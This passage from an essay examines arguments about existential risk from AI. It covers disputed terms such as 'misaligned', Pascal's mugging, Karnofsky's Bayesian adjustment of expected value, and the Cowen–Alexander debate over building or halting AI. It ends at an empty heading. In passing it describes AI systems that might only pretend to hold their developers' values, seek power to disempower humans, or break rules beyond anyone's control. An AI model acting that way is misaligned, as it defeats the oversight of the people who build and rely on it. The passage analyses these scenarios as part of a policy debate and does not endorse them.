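"Wrong goals" is similarly ambiguous. In MIRI's argument that developers cannot instil the goals they intend, "wrong" means something like "not exactly as intended", but in its argument that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would destroy humanity, the word has to mean "bad enough to kill everyone". Grace points out that people's values also differ from one another, and that nobody knows how close an AI's values must be for the result to be acceptable. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, because a future designed without one of them, such as our dislike of boredom, could be terrible. Grace answers that a face without a nose also looks terrible, but programs that learn from photographs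 of faces almost never leave out the nose.

The comparison is imperfect because nobody can inspect an AI's values the way anyone can see whether a generated face has a nose. Grace accepts that a system might only pretend to have the values its developers wanted, in which case its real values could be almost anything. Her objection shows that proponents need to say how wrong the goals would be, but not that the goals would be nearly right.

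Writers also use "misaligned" differently. Carlsmith asks only whether a system would seek power in unintended ways in the situations it meets, so a system with slightly odd goals that never sought power would not count as misaligned. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) restates his argument with separate claims that some AI systems will have goals at odds with human ones, and that some of these systems will seek power. The same harmless system would count as misaligned in the review. Evidence that training often produces slightly odd goals would therefore support the review's claim about goals but give little support to Carlsmith's premise.

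Even Carlsmith and Soares were not estimating quite the same thing. Soares says he replaced Carlsmith's definition of dangerous AI with his own idea of "AI systems worth worrying about", and that some of their apparent disagreement (5% versus 77%) might come from this.

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued for "measured skepticism" about the doom argument in a talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018). In a later interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris 2020), he examined Nick Bostrom's version of the argument and what he called the "brain in a box" scenario, in which one very capable system appears suddenly in a world with nothing much like it. If abilities instead grow smoothly, people should meet weaker forms of the problem first. Superintelligence could arrive either way, but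 it is much more likely to catch everyone unprepared if it arrives suddenly.

Garfinkel has also suggested that the arguments for worrying about AI have drifted. That should bother anyone who remembers the clever arguer with the two boxes, since the reasons have changed while the conclusion has stayed the same. Carlsmith sees some drift, but says that he and many people he knows have kept the same basic idea, that very capable artificial agents with bad objectives might have reasons to disempower humans. He tries to limit the drift by defining his terms at the start. By "more intelligent than humans" he means better at things like planning, learning and communicating, and he excludes broader notions such as "solving problems" or "achieving objectives".

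Formal mathematics does not remove the difficulty. Some researchers have tried to prove that agents with many different goals would seek power. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad has to clarify what it means to say that different goals lead to similar behaviour before raising five challenges to the theorems. A proof guarantees its conclusion only for "power" as the theorem defines it, and somebody still has to show that this kind of power would disempower humanity.

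### Which version of the criticism succeeds

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who writes on the EA Forum, is uneasy about estimates such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), he attributes this partly to the extra uncertainty that comes from "chains of reasoning with imperfect concepts". He is also wary of arguments that begin with an arbitrarily powerful AI. Such an AI would be very dangerous, but that does not mean the next few systems will be.

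His other reasons concern who makes the arguments. If people spend more effort finding and spreading arguments for doom than arguments against it, a reader will meet more good arguments for doom even if equally good ones exist on the other side. Carlsmith says much the same about himself, since most of the people he discusses AI with are friends and colleagues who are heavily selected for being worried. *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, a sympathetic response to the 2018 talk, says that the field has "no good critics". It says that well-known sceptics such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun find the arguments too obviously misguided to be worth engaging with in detail. If so, the lack of a decisive refutation was weaker evidence for the argument than it seemed.

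Sempere still thinks the risk is important, but he objects to treating doom as "certain or close to certain", and that objection succeeds. A proponent who concedes that the meaning of "goal" or "wrong" might shift between steps has conceded some chance that the argument is unsound. Unless that chance is small, MIRI can't justify its 90% without separate support. But a long argument can't be ignored just because it is long. Carlsmith wrote out six steps, gave two of them only 40%, and later put the risk above 10%.

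## Whether expected value can guide action on guessed probabilities

Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at Carlsmith's original 5% thinks it probably won't happen, but may still want society to spend a lot to prevent it. The usual reason is expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. By this measure, with about eight billion people alive, a 5% chance that everyone dies is as bad as 400 million certain deaths.

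Critics answer that expected-value reasoning can justify anything, because a large enough stake makes the product of stake and probability large, however small the probability is. If nobody can check the probability, a person can make up both numbers to support whatever conclusion she likes.

### Pascal's mugging

In the seventeenth century Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss, if there is any chance that God exists. A standard reply is that there are many possible gods, including some who would punish the belief, so the infinite rewards and punishments cancel out. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) describes a finite version that is harder to dismiss. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our simulated world to kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it. The arrows stand for repeated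 exponentiation, and even 3^^^3, which is far smaller, is a tower of powers containing more than seven trillion threes.

The stranger is surely lying, but the calculation needs a probability that he isn't. Solomonoff induction assigns a lower probability to a hypothesis the more information it takes to describe. His threat takes little information to describe, even though it contains an enormous number, 3^^^^3, so he can raise the stakes much faster than the probability falls. Yudkowsky imagines a probability with as many zeros after the decimal point as the Bible has characters, and multiplying it by 3^^^^3 still gives practically 3^^^^3.

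A LessWrong reader objected that the stranger might kill the people even if he got the money, so the possibilities cancel out. Another replied that people keep their word slightly more often than chance. With a stake this large, even a slight difference in probability determines which choice has the higher expected value.

Nick Bostrom turned the problem into a short dialogue in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon promises Pascal a fantastic reward if he hands over his wallet. Pascal names a tiny probability that the mugger will deliver, and the mugger raises the offer enough to offset it. Choosing a very low probability doesn't protect Pascal if the mugger can respond with a larger offer.

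One response is to cap how much any outcome can matter, but then a billion extra deaths would hardly count once things were bad enough. Another is to ignore very small probabilities, but a driver who did that might never wear a seat belt on short trips, even though the risks add up over many trips.

Yudkowsky had no satisfactory solution. He worried that an AI built to calculate this way would pay, because it would lack whatever makes people dismiss the mugger. He wrote, "I'd sooner question my grasp of “rationality” than give five dollars". One of the strongest defenders of explicit reasoning thus trusted an intuition over a calculation he could not fault, much as Alexander does with theories about the Bronze Age.

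### Karnofsky's adjustment

Some donors used the same reasoning with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell. They told him that charities working against human extinction must be the best ones, because "any imaginable probability of success" gave them the highest expected value. He replied with an example in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). You can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but you make a wild guess that giving $1,000 to medical research would save two lives. If you take the guess at face value, you should let the child drown.

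Review sites have a simpler version of the problem. A restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars is probably not better than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate handled this by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average of 3.66. The same adjustment would give the first restaurant a score of 3.97 and the second 4.70.

Karnofsky wanted to treat estimates of how much good an action does in a similar way. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. Suppose that before seeing an estimate you expect actions of this kind to have an average value of *m*, with variance *s*². You then see an estimate *e*, whose error has variance *t*². If both follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), then

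adjusted value = (*t*²*m* + *s*²*e*) / (*s*² + *t*²).

The rougher the estimate, the closer the result stays to *m*. Suppose *m* and *s* are both 1, and someone claims that an action is worth 1,000, with an error *t* of 1,000. The adjusted value is 1,001,000 / 1,000,001, or about 1.001. A claim of a million with an error of a million gives about 1.000001, so the larger claim has less effect. The mugger therefore gains nothing by raising his offer, provided that the error grows along with it.

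This is a much larger correction than people usually make. Someone who thinks she is being cautious may say that the claim of a million is 99.99% likely to be worthless, but that still leaves an expected value of 100. For this reason, Karnofsky objected to how the paper by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg allows for mistaken arguments, which he thought could make aggressive claims look conservative. Toby Ord agreed in the comments that people should adjust rough estimates, but he did not agree that normal or similar distributions were right for such cases.

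The weak point is the bell curve, which with *m* and *s* equal to 1 treats a value of 1,000 as practically impossible before any evidence comes in. In *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, an essay that MIRI funded, Steven Kaas (2013) calculates that ten standard deviations from the centre, the curve is only about 10⁻²² as high as at its peak. He cites Carl Shulman, who pointed out that vaccination in poor countries can save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charities in rich ones. A donor with a bell-curve prior would have had great trouble believing this, although it was true.

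A high estimate does matter under a prior with a heavier tail, meaning one that leaves more room for extreme values. Suppose, using invented numbers, that most actions are worth 1 but one in a thousand is worth 1,000, and that an estimate of 1,000 is four times as likely for the exceptional actions as for the ordinary ones. The estimate raises the chance that the action is exceptional from 0.1% to about 0.4%, which makes its expected value about 5, still far below 1,000.

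Karnofsky thought the crucial issue was whether the probability of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. If a claim 100 times as large is 1,000 times less probable, it starts with a tenth of the expected value, and evidence ten times as strong makes up the difference. But if it is only ten times less probable, it starts with ten times the expected value, and the mugger can again succeed by making a bigger claim.

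The result depends on a prior that nobody can look up. Karnofsky accepted this and did not recommend using his formula to choose charities. He thought he was drawing on far more information than he could name and justify, so a formal prior might be much less accurate than his intuition. When formulas were too rough, he preferred to state an intuition openly and let others criticize it. He admitted this could become an excuse for believing whatever he wanted.

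Amodei largely agreed. He compared some expected-value calculations to explaining the Second World War by simulating every particle on Earth, and warned that written probabilities have a "dangerously seductive quality" because they make the caveats seem to disappear. In the same discussion he said the existential risks he took seriously were mainly asteroid impacts and nuclear war. His later career suggests that he changed his mind, so informal judgment needs correcting too.

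### The optimizer's curse

If you choose the option with the highest estimated value, it will probably disappoint you, even if your estimates are unbiased. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Suppose 100 charities are equally good, and the errors in your estimates of them are independent and follow a bell curve. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations too high. With only three charities, the figure is about 0.85. Since rough estimates vary most, you will also tend to choose a charity you know little about.

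This should worry anyone who chose AI risk by comparing rough estimates for many causes. It doesn't follow that the estimate for AI is too high by any particular amount, or that another cause is better.

Coverage Critic (2019) notes that informal, intuitive comparisons are also subject to the optimizer's curse, because a person who goes with whatever feels most promising is still choosing the top option from uncertain impressions. Coverage Critic also doubts that the Bayesian adjustment solves the problem. The essay's title includes "wrong-way reductions", Chapman's phrase for replacing a messy problem with a tidier one that is at least as hard to solve. Finding the correct prior for every possible use of money is a fair example.

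### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Karnofsky (2014), in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, described cluster thinking, an alternative that comes closer to the post-rationalist view than anything else from writers close to the rationalists. In sequence thinking, a person uses one model. She divides a decision into questions, makes her best guess on each and accepts whatever follows. In cluster thinking, she considers the decision from several perspectives, some of them crude, and weighs their conclusions against one another. One perspective might be a detailed calculation, and another the observation that similar plans have usually gone badly.

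The difference shows up when one perspective produces an enormous number. The essay compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one that does research to improve the odds of space colonization. In a single calculation, the number of people who might someday live in space can outweigh every other consideration. A cluster thinker limits how much any uncertain perspective can count, so a shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times better gets no more weight than one that it is ten times better.

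GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* compares two actions that are each given a 50% chance of success, when the reasoning behind one of those estimates is much less certain. Ordinary expected-value reasoning treats the two actions alike, but a cluster thinker is more hesitant to take the one with the less certain reasoning.

Nobody has a formula for the weights, so this method depends on the kind of judgment that Chapman says formal methods cannot supply. But Karnofsky keeps explicit models, and he thinks each style has a drawback. People who rely on sequence thinking ask naive questions about unfamiliar subjects but eventually understand them more deeply, while cluster thinkers often start with reasonable beliefs but improve much less with study. That is a reason to use some of both styles on a subject as new as superintelligence.

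Cluster thinking also doesn't show that worrying about AI is a mistake. Karnofsky agreed with the title of Kaas's essay, and thought a vast possible gain neither disqualified a cause nor established that it was a good one.

### Whether the probability is tiny

Proponents reply to the comparison with Pascal that their probabilities aren't tiny. Carlsmith estimated 5% and later more than 10%, and MIRI's estimate is far higher. Nobody calls it Pascal's mugging when a pilot returns to the airport because of a 5% chance of a crash. According to the EA Forum's entry on Pascal's mugging, people sometimes misapply the term to any case with high stakes, whatever the probability. Yudkowsky has said that he invented the term for something he considered a fallacy, and that people worried about extinction shouldn't argue from low probabilities of large impacts.

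The reply answers the objection that the doom argument has to rely on a tiny probability. It also means the argument doesn't have to count the value of distant future generations, since the eight billion people alive today are enough of a stake.

But the expected value of an action depends on how much it would reduce the chance of catastrophe, and an estimate of that chance doesn't establish the size of the reduction. Suppose, for illustration, that a $1 billion research programme would lower the risk from 5% to 4.99%. That saves 800,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. If the programme were a tenth as effective, each life would cost $12,500, and if it made dangerous AI arrive sooner, it might cause more deaths than it prevented. Karnofsky had argued that MIRI's own approach to building safe AI was unnecessarily dangerous.

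Kaas partly answers this by comparing it to elections and medical research. A single dollar or hour rarely changes the outcome of an election or leads to a medical discovery, but people don't consider campaigns or medical research absurd for that reason. The comparison is right, although medical researchers can use past successes to estimate what their money achieves.

### Whether the numbers mean anything

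A more serious objection is that "5%" and "90%" don't measure anything. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, then his doctoral student, make this case in the most detail in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They say there are only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic.

One way to estimate a probability is to count similar events, as insurers do with car accidents, but we can learn little from past events about whether people will lose control of a superintelligence. Another is to calculate from a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and know how size relates to frequency. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI and the governments that regulate it. That leaves personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting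 probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to a tournament in which the higher estimates from AI experts were at least 100 times the lower estimates from skilled forecasters.

A good track record on other questions isn't enough to make a forecaster's estimate of a small probability trustworthy, because it can't show whether someone who says 1% should have said one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters, one who knows the exact probability of every event and another who is identical except that she never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about 100 million forecasts to tell reliably who was better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

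This is an excellent argument about very small probabilities, but it is weaker against MIRI, because someone who often says 90% when she should say 1% will soon have a terrible record. However, being good at predicting elections may not make anyone good at predicting superintelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that policymakers understand these probability estimates. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. They consider that about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist.

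Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024), a podcast episode released the following week, accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian epistemology. A Bayesian can assign a probability to anything she is uncertain about, including an event that can happen only once. But they had already largely conceded this, citing Scott Alexander. They argue that governments need reasons they can give to people who disagree, especially when a policy is costly or restricts what those people may do.

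Molly Hickman, who disclosed that she worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, gave a more practical defence of numerical forecasts in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argued that they make people accountable, because others can see who predicts AI progress accurately, and that they work well alongside scenarios and other tools. This argument supports forecasts of what AI will be able to do next year, but it gives little support to forecasts of extinction, because nobody would survive to score a correct one.

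Narayanan and Kapoor had said that restricting AI development was likely to *increase* existential risk. In a comment on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published the essay, Aryeh Englander asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. They wanted policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and he thought the policies should also help if the risk is high.

Another reader noticed that a probability of doom means little unless the person giving it specifies what people do about the danger. An astronomer can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact if nobody tries to deflect the asteroid. There is no similar baseline for AI, because companies work to make their systems controllable as part of making them useful. MIRI partly avoids this problem by giving its 90% as the probability if there is no aggressive policy response. Two people who say "10%" and "50%"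 without stating a condition may be assuming different amounts of effort to prevent doom rather than disagreeing about AI.

### Doctorow's wager

The comparison with Pascal is still popular. Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology critic, made it in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), published on his site Pluralistic after he appeared on a panel in Montreal with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who had insisted that the mere possibility of superhuman AI doing terrible harm made it irresponsible not to take precautions. Doctorow, who doesn't think current methods will lead to intelligence, asks, "how do you know when you've lost?" He says people have spent more than $1.4 trillion on AI, and if another $2–3 trillion doesn't produce a superintelligence, believers can ask for more.

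That is a good question for anyone whose prediction has no date. But the companies are spending those trillions to build AI, while Bengio wants to make it safer, so their spending is a strange objection to *his* wager. Doctorow also says Bengio is "very certain" that AI is about to become superhuman. The argument looks like Pascal's wager to Doctorow because he thinks the probability is close to zero, and that probability is what he and Bengio disagree about.

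Bengio wants an international group to provide open, auditable AI as a public good. Doctorow wants open replacements for the American technology that other countries depend on, because he fears the corporations that control it. He ends by proposing that they build the replacements first and then fight the superintelligence together if it still threatens. Like the policies that Narayanan and Kapoor favour, the plan would be useful even if Bengio is wrong. Englander's condition also applies, so the plan has to be enough, and soon enough, if Bengio is right.

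### Which uses of expected value survive

These objections defeat the claim that reducing extinction risk must be the best use of money because the stakes are so large. They also defeat calculations that take a rough estimate and allow for error only by multiplying it by a small probability. Kaas's essay, for example, cites an estimate that each dollar of AI risk research saves eight lives, and compares this with health charities that save a life for $1,000. By this calculation, the research is the better use of money unless the chance that the estimate is right is below about one in 8,000. The reasoning is the same as in Karnofsky's 99.99% example, and it leaves out the possibility that the research does harm.

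Expected value is more useful for finding out how high a probability would have to be before it changed a decision. Suppose a precaution would cut the risk of everyone dying by a tenth and costs $1 billion, which could otherwise save 100,000 lives at $10,000 each. It is worth the money if the risk, *p*, satisfies

0.1 × *p* × 8 billion > 100,000,

or in other words if *p* is above one in 8,000. Carlsmith and MIRI can both support it without settling whose number is better, and so can a sceptic who thinks the risk is one in a thousand. (They still have to agree that it would cut the risk by about a tenth.) If the precaution costs $1 trillion, the threshold at the same rate is 12.5%. Now 5% and 90% give opposite answers, and someone who doesn't trust either number can't get a decision out of the formula.

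## What distrust of the argument implies for building AI

Someone who trusts neither a 5% nor a 90% estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity still has to favour some policy, because AI companies keep building while she decides. If she also distrusts the arguments that AI will bring enormous benefits, she needs a default policy for when the arguments settle nothing. She could favour carrying on and correcting mistakes as they appear, building slowly and within limits, or refusing to build superintelligence, at least until somebody shows how to do it safely.

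Decision theorists have rules for choosing without probabilities, but the rules disagree. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the results are worth this much:

| | AI proves easy to control | AI proves hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 100 | −1,000 |
| Build slowly | 80 | −50 |
| Do not build | 0 | 0 |

Not building has the least bad worst case, so it is the right choice under the maximin rule. Under minimax regret, the right choice is the option that could fall least far short of whatever turns out to have been best. That is building slowly, which could fall short by only 50, compared with 100 for not building and 1,000 for carrying on. Someone who cares only about the best possible result would carry on.

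Both the choice of rule and the numbers are judgments. If the possible loss from building slowly were 200 instead of 50, minimax regret would also favour not building. She also has to judge whether all three options are open, since the best-known argument for going ahead is that not all of them are.

### Cowen's case for going ahead

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, shares the post-rationalists' distrust of long-range reasoning, though he is not one of them. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), published on Marginal Revolution, he points out that people who saw the first printing presses had little idea what would follow. The press made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible but also brought the writings of Lenin and Hitler, and he would still choose to have it. He thinks people can imperfectly predict the short-term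 effects of a radical technology, but nobody is good at predicting even the medium-term ones.

He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism" and declines to debate the doom argument on its own terms. Every specific scenario is pretty unlikely, he says, and extinction is one distant possibility among many. He also thinks that arguing makes people gloomy. It is easier to describe destruction than to explain how a transformed society would work, so an unfamiliar future looks worse the longer people talk about it.

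Cowen anticipates the objection that nobody would board a plane if they were radically uncertain whether it could land. He answers that staying on the ground is not an option. Most living Americans have known only American dominance and slow technological change, and he expects that period to end whatever anyone decides about AI. Since he thinks upheaval is coming anyway, he argues that people should at least get something in return, such as cheap intelligence, help with other existential risks and a longer American lead over China. He sees no prospect of an international agreement to wait, but he supports work on alignment and has funded some.

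### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody has any idea how a situation will turn out, it will be fine. He imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. Nobody would find it reassuring that the aliens' behavior was impossible to predict.

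He then looks for a better version of Cowen's argument and rejects three. One uses base rates, or how often similar things have happened before. About a hundred major inventions have not killed humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But Alexander replies that a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times in human evolution, which suggests a risk near 100%. A reader of Astral Codex Ten added that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but would have trouble wiping out the mice around them. Choosing among these comparisons is as hard as answering the original question.

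Another version counts scenarios. If killing everyone is one of a hundred things the aliens might do, the chance of it seems to be 1%. But anyone can lower that figure by inventing extra harmless scenarios, such as aliens whose religion requires them to hand out gingerbread. The remaining version assigns zero probability to anything unproven. According to Alexander, doctors made this mistake when they said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people.

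A similar mistake appears in *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an EA Forum post which argues that estimates should start at zero because that is the base rate for human extinction. Bayes' theorem multiplies a person's starting odds, so someone who took this advice literally would stay at zero no matter how much evidence of danger she saw.

Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty is not much better. It assigns a 50% probability to "bloxors are greeblic" if you know nothing about either term. But it also assigns 50% each to bloxors being red, blue and green, which adds up to 150% even if bloxors can only be one colour. As Chapman would point out, somebody first has to decide how to divide up the possibilities. Alexander doesn't use this rule for AI. He thought about the risk a lot before putting the chance of extinction at 33%.

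High estimates can also come from ignorance. Ben Garfinkel observed on the EA Forum that people tend to worry most about the existential risks that are hardest to analyse. He thinks it can be reasonable to give such a risk a probability of around 10% on first hearing of it. The estimate may then stay at 10% only because nobody has learned enough to lower it.

### Cowen's answer

Cowen called Alexander's post "a gross misrepresentation" in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023). He said that Alexander had ignored China and Cowen's own critical point, that all this is happening anyway. He also said that Alexander had not considered Friedrich Hayek's argument that no central planner can gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people, or Knightian uncertainty, the economist Frank Knight's category for cases in which nobody can assign probabilities.

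He has a point. Alexander's summary leaves out how Cowen gets from uncertainty to action, and that step doesn't assume AI will turn out fine. The table gives not building a value of 0 whatever happens. But if another country builds the same system and can't control it, everyone gets the −1,000 anyway, so refusing to build is no safer than building.

But Cowen is now making forecasts. He says that language models are popular, cheap to run and useful to businesses and armies, that regulators won't ban them, and that the CHIPS Act, an American law to support chip-making, is unlikely to change China's medium-term trajectory. He had just written that nobody is good at predicting the medium-term results of technologies like this one. He also expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably. He could reply that he knows more about Washington than anyone knows about superintelligence, which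 is probably true, but it makes his case for going ahead depend on political predictions that may be wrong. (In 2026 some AI companies did pause parts of their work.)

Alexander replied again, as he mentions in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270*. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #6*, Alexander said that whether it is wise to build such an AI and whether anyone can prevent it are separate questions. He compared AI to climate change. If China won't stop burning coal, that is a serious problem, but it isn't a reason for everyone else to give up. Mowshowitz adds that people were lucky with the climate, because solar and wind power turned out to be fairly competitive. Nobody knows whether safe AI will be able to compete with unsafe AI.

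Alexander later answered the argument about China with figures, which Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarizes. The United States had about ten times as much computing power as China, and safety rules would add at most 1–2% to the cost of training a model, so even a 2% increase would only reduce the lead to about 9.8 times. This is a good defence of modest rules, but a country that stopped developing AI altogether would eventually lose any lead.

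Mowshowitz makes a more basic objection in his *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn*. He would be agnostic about most technologies, and about AI in the short term, but not about AI above some threshold of intelligence. Cowen treats doom as one particular story that requires many things to happen. Mowshowitz thinks that once people are no longer in control, most outcomes are bad and the details hardly matter. As with Chapman's point about incomplete lists, uncertainty doesn't favour either side. One of Mowshowitz's readers observed that an engineer can tell that a reactor design might melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to society. At least some of the doom argument is a similar claim about a design.

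### Chesterton's fence

Chesterton's rule, from his book *The Thing* (1929), is that nobody should clear away a fence before finding out what it is for. Anyone who rejects the doom argument out of respect for custom should apply this rule to AI too. AI companies want their systems to do work that people now do in schools, courts and offices, and those institutions probably serve purposes that nobody has written down. Junior lawyers, for instance, learn to be senior lawyers partly by reading dull contracts. A firm that gives those contracts to AI might discover fifteen years later that it has nobody ready to promote. The damage from Prussian forestry took even longer to appear.

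Cowen could use Chesterton's fence to defend building AI, since people in free societies have long invented things without asking permission. He writes that Americans "designed/tolerated" a decentralized society so that it could take plunges like this one. Alexander answered that they had really designed it for "excellence at strangling innovation", and that this was what the situation needed for once.

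Chesterton's rule requires people to ask what each custom is for, though it doesn't determine which custom is the fence. People leave inventors alone largely because inventors' failures usually hurt few people and teach everybody else something. That reason applies to most AI products, but not to a machine whose first serious failure could kill everyone, if MIRI is right that such a machine is possible.

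### Optimistic arguments are long too

Predictions that AI will be wonderful are also explicit arguments about something nobody has seen. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm a16z, promises "a much better world with AI" on the firm's website and attributes fear of it to the moral panic that he says every important technology has set off. In *AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human. Are We Ready?*, Cowen and Balwit (2025) foresee a possible age of unprecedented flourishing, along with a crisis about what it means to be a person. Cowen can change his mind about how much anyone can foresee, but radical agnosticism would rule out predicting flourishing as well as extinction.

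Suppose that a flourishing future needs AI to keep improving, its developers to control it, its benefits to reach most people, and governments not to go to war over it. If each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance of all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Anyone who dismisses the doom argument for having six steps should be equally hard on this one. (Yudkowsky's warning about multiple stages applies here too. A society that manages to control AI may also be good at avoiding wars.)

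Optimists have one advantage in that some of AI's benefits have already arrived. A programmer whose AI has just found a bug doesn't need a forecast to know that the AI is useful. These benefits are a good reason to keep existing systems, but they give little support to building a superintelligence, which would be useful or dangerous for different reasons.

### Errors that people survive

Cowen asked Alexander to consider that people can't fix more of the safety problems until they see more progress. This is the usual argument for continuing to develop AI, and it fits what the students in Derex's experiment did with their wheels. But the students could try a bad setting because the worst result was a slow wheel.

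A series of harmless AI systems doesn't show that the next one will be harmless. Readers of Astral Codex Ten quote an example from Alexander in which safety researchers worry about models trained with 10²³ calculations, then about models trained with 10²⁴, and both turn out to be safe. People conclude that the worriers are always wrong. But if each of five such steps carried a 10% risk of disaster, the chance of getting through all five would still be 59%. Five safe results would be strong evidence against a 90% risk at each step, since the chance of getting through all five would then be only one in 100,000.

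Building AI slowly is meant to keep mistakes small enough to learn from. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Cowen worried about its effect on small projects that might be curing cancer. Mowshowitz answered in *AI #6* that these projects would carry on as before, because he thought at most three companies could train such a system within six months. A YouGov poll found that 69% of Americans supported a pause, though Mowshowitz thought the wording had inflated the figure.

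An alternative is to regulate how people use AI but not its development. Mowshowitz thinks this is best for present-day harms. This approach stops working if a system can break the rules by itself, because by then the system exists and nobody may be able to make it obey.

In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Aschenbrenner uses the Covid pandemic as an example of a middle course. One camp wanted permanent lockdown and another wanted to let the virus spread, but he says a few sensible people in influential positions chose to produce vaccines as fast as possible, with masks and voluntary distancing in the meantime. He wants a similar crash programme for alignment. Cowen might not object, since he recommended Aschenbrenner's writing on alignment in the same list of links where he answered Alexander. But researchers could test a Covid vaccine on volunteers and count the infections, and nobody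 has an equivalent test for whether a superintelligence has the right goals.

### A halt is also a grand plan

The best post-rationalist argument against halting AI comes from James C. Scott. To enforce a worldwide halt, governments would have to find out who owns the advanced chips, where they are and what people are running on them. They would be making an industry legible in order to control it, based on a theory. Officials may keep these powers even if the theory is wrong. Cowen (2023), in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, complains that people who worry about AI are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state.

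Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal included a willingness to bomb data centres that violated the ban. Cowen thought that an argument that consistently leads there might need "a rather radical reexamination" of its premises and method. Like Goetz, he treated a repulsive conclusion as a warning that the argument may be wrong. That is sensible, but many people are also repelled by Cowen's own conclusion that people should take an unknown risk with everyone's life.

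A ban also requires less knowledge than Scott's foresters needed. They decided what would grow on every acre, so they had to understand the whole forest, whereas a ban on one kind of machine leaves people free to do everything else in their own way. And the AI industry looks a little like the spruce plantation, because a few companies sell a few similar models to do work that millions of people used to do in different ways. Scott would probably have noticed the resemblance. *Markets and Metis* (2024) explains that he and Hayek both thought central planners destroy knowledge, but Scott thought capitalist markets simplify things harmfully too, so Hayek supports Cowen better than Scott does.

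In *Seeing Like a State*, Scott recommends taking small steps, preferably reversible ones, and expecting surprises. Governments can lift a mistaken ban on AI development, though by then some people will have died of diseases that AI might have helped to cure. People may be unable to undo the creation of a superintelligence. Scott's advice therefore favours building slowly over rushing, and stopping before any irreversible step, but he doesn't explain how to recognize such a step in advance.

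### Why Chapman and Rao disagree

Chapman and Rao both distrust neat arguments about superintelligence, but Chapman wants to shut AI down and Rao has called it an ordinary engineering risk. Neither conclusion follows from that distrust, so Chapman and Rao must disagree about something else.

Chapman and Rao put the burden of proof on different people. Chapman thinks anyone who wants to build AI should first find a specific path to a good result, while Rao asks people who fear superintelligence to say something definite first. Nobody can currently satisfy either of them, so the choice of who bears the burden largely determines the policy. Each side also puts the burden on the other in less careful arguments. When someone on Astral Codex Ten said he was not convinced that language models could become generally intelligent, another reader called this "null hypothesis football", in which each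 side assumes it is right until the other proves otherwise.

Chapman and Rao also disagree about whether people will be able to correct their mistakes. Ordinary risk management depends on investigators who can work out what went wrong and on companies or governments that act on what they find. If AI damages people's ability to make sense of the world, as Chapman fears, the investigators will do their job badly or nobody will believe them. This is their most useful disagreement, because people can look for the damage in courts, elections and scientific journals without waiting for a superintelligence.

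Rao and Chapman also expect different benefits from AI. Rao thinks it can give people centuries of experience, but Chapman knows of no detailed scenario that ends well. Someone who shared Chapman's fears and Rao's hopes would probably want to build AI slowly. Rao seems to have reached a similar position by September 2026.

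## What forecasts and events up to 2026 show

People can settle a few parts of this dispute by comparing predictions with what happened, without judging anyone's reasoning. This works only for predictions specific enough to be proved wrong, and most predictions about AI were not. The best source of specific predictions is a 2022 forecasting tournament, because its organizers fixed the questions before anyone knew the answers.

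### The 2022 tournament

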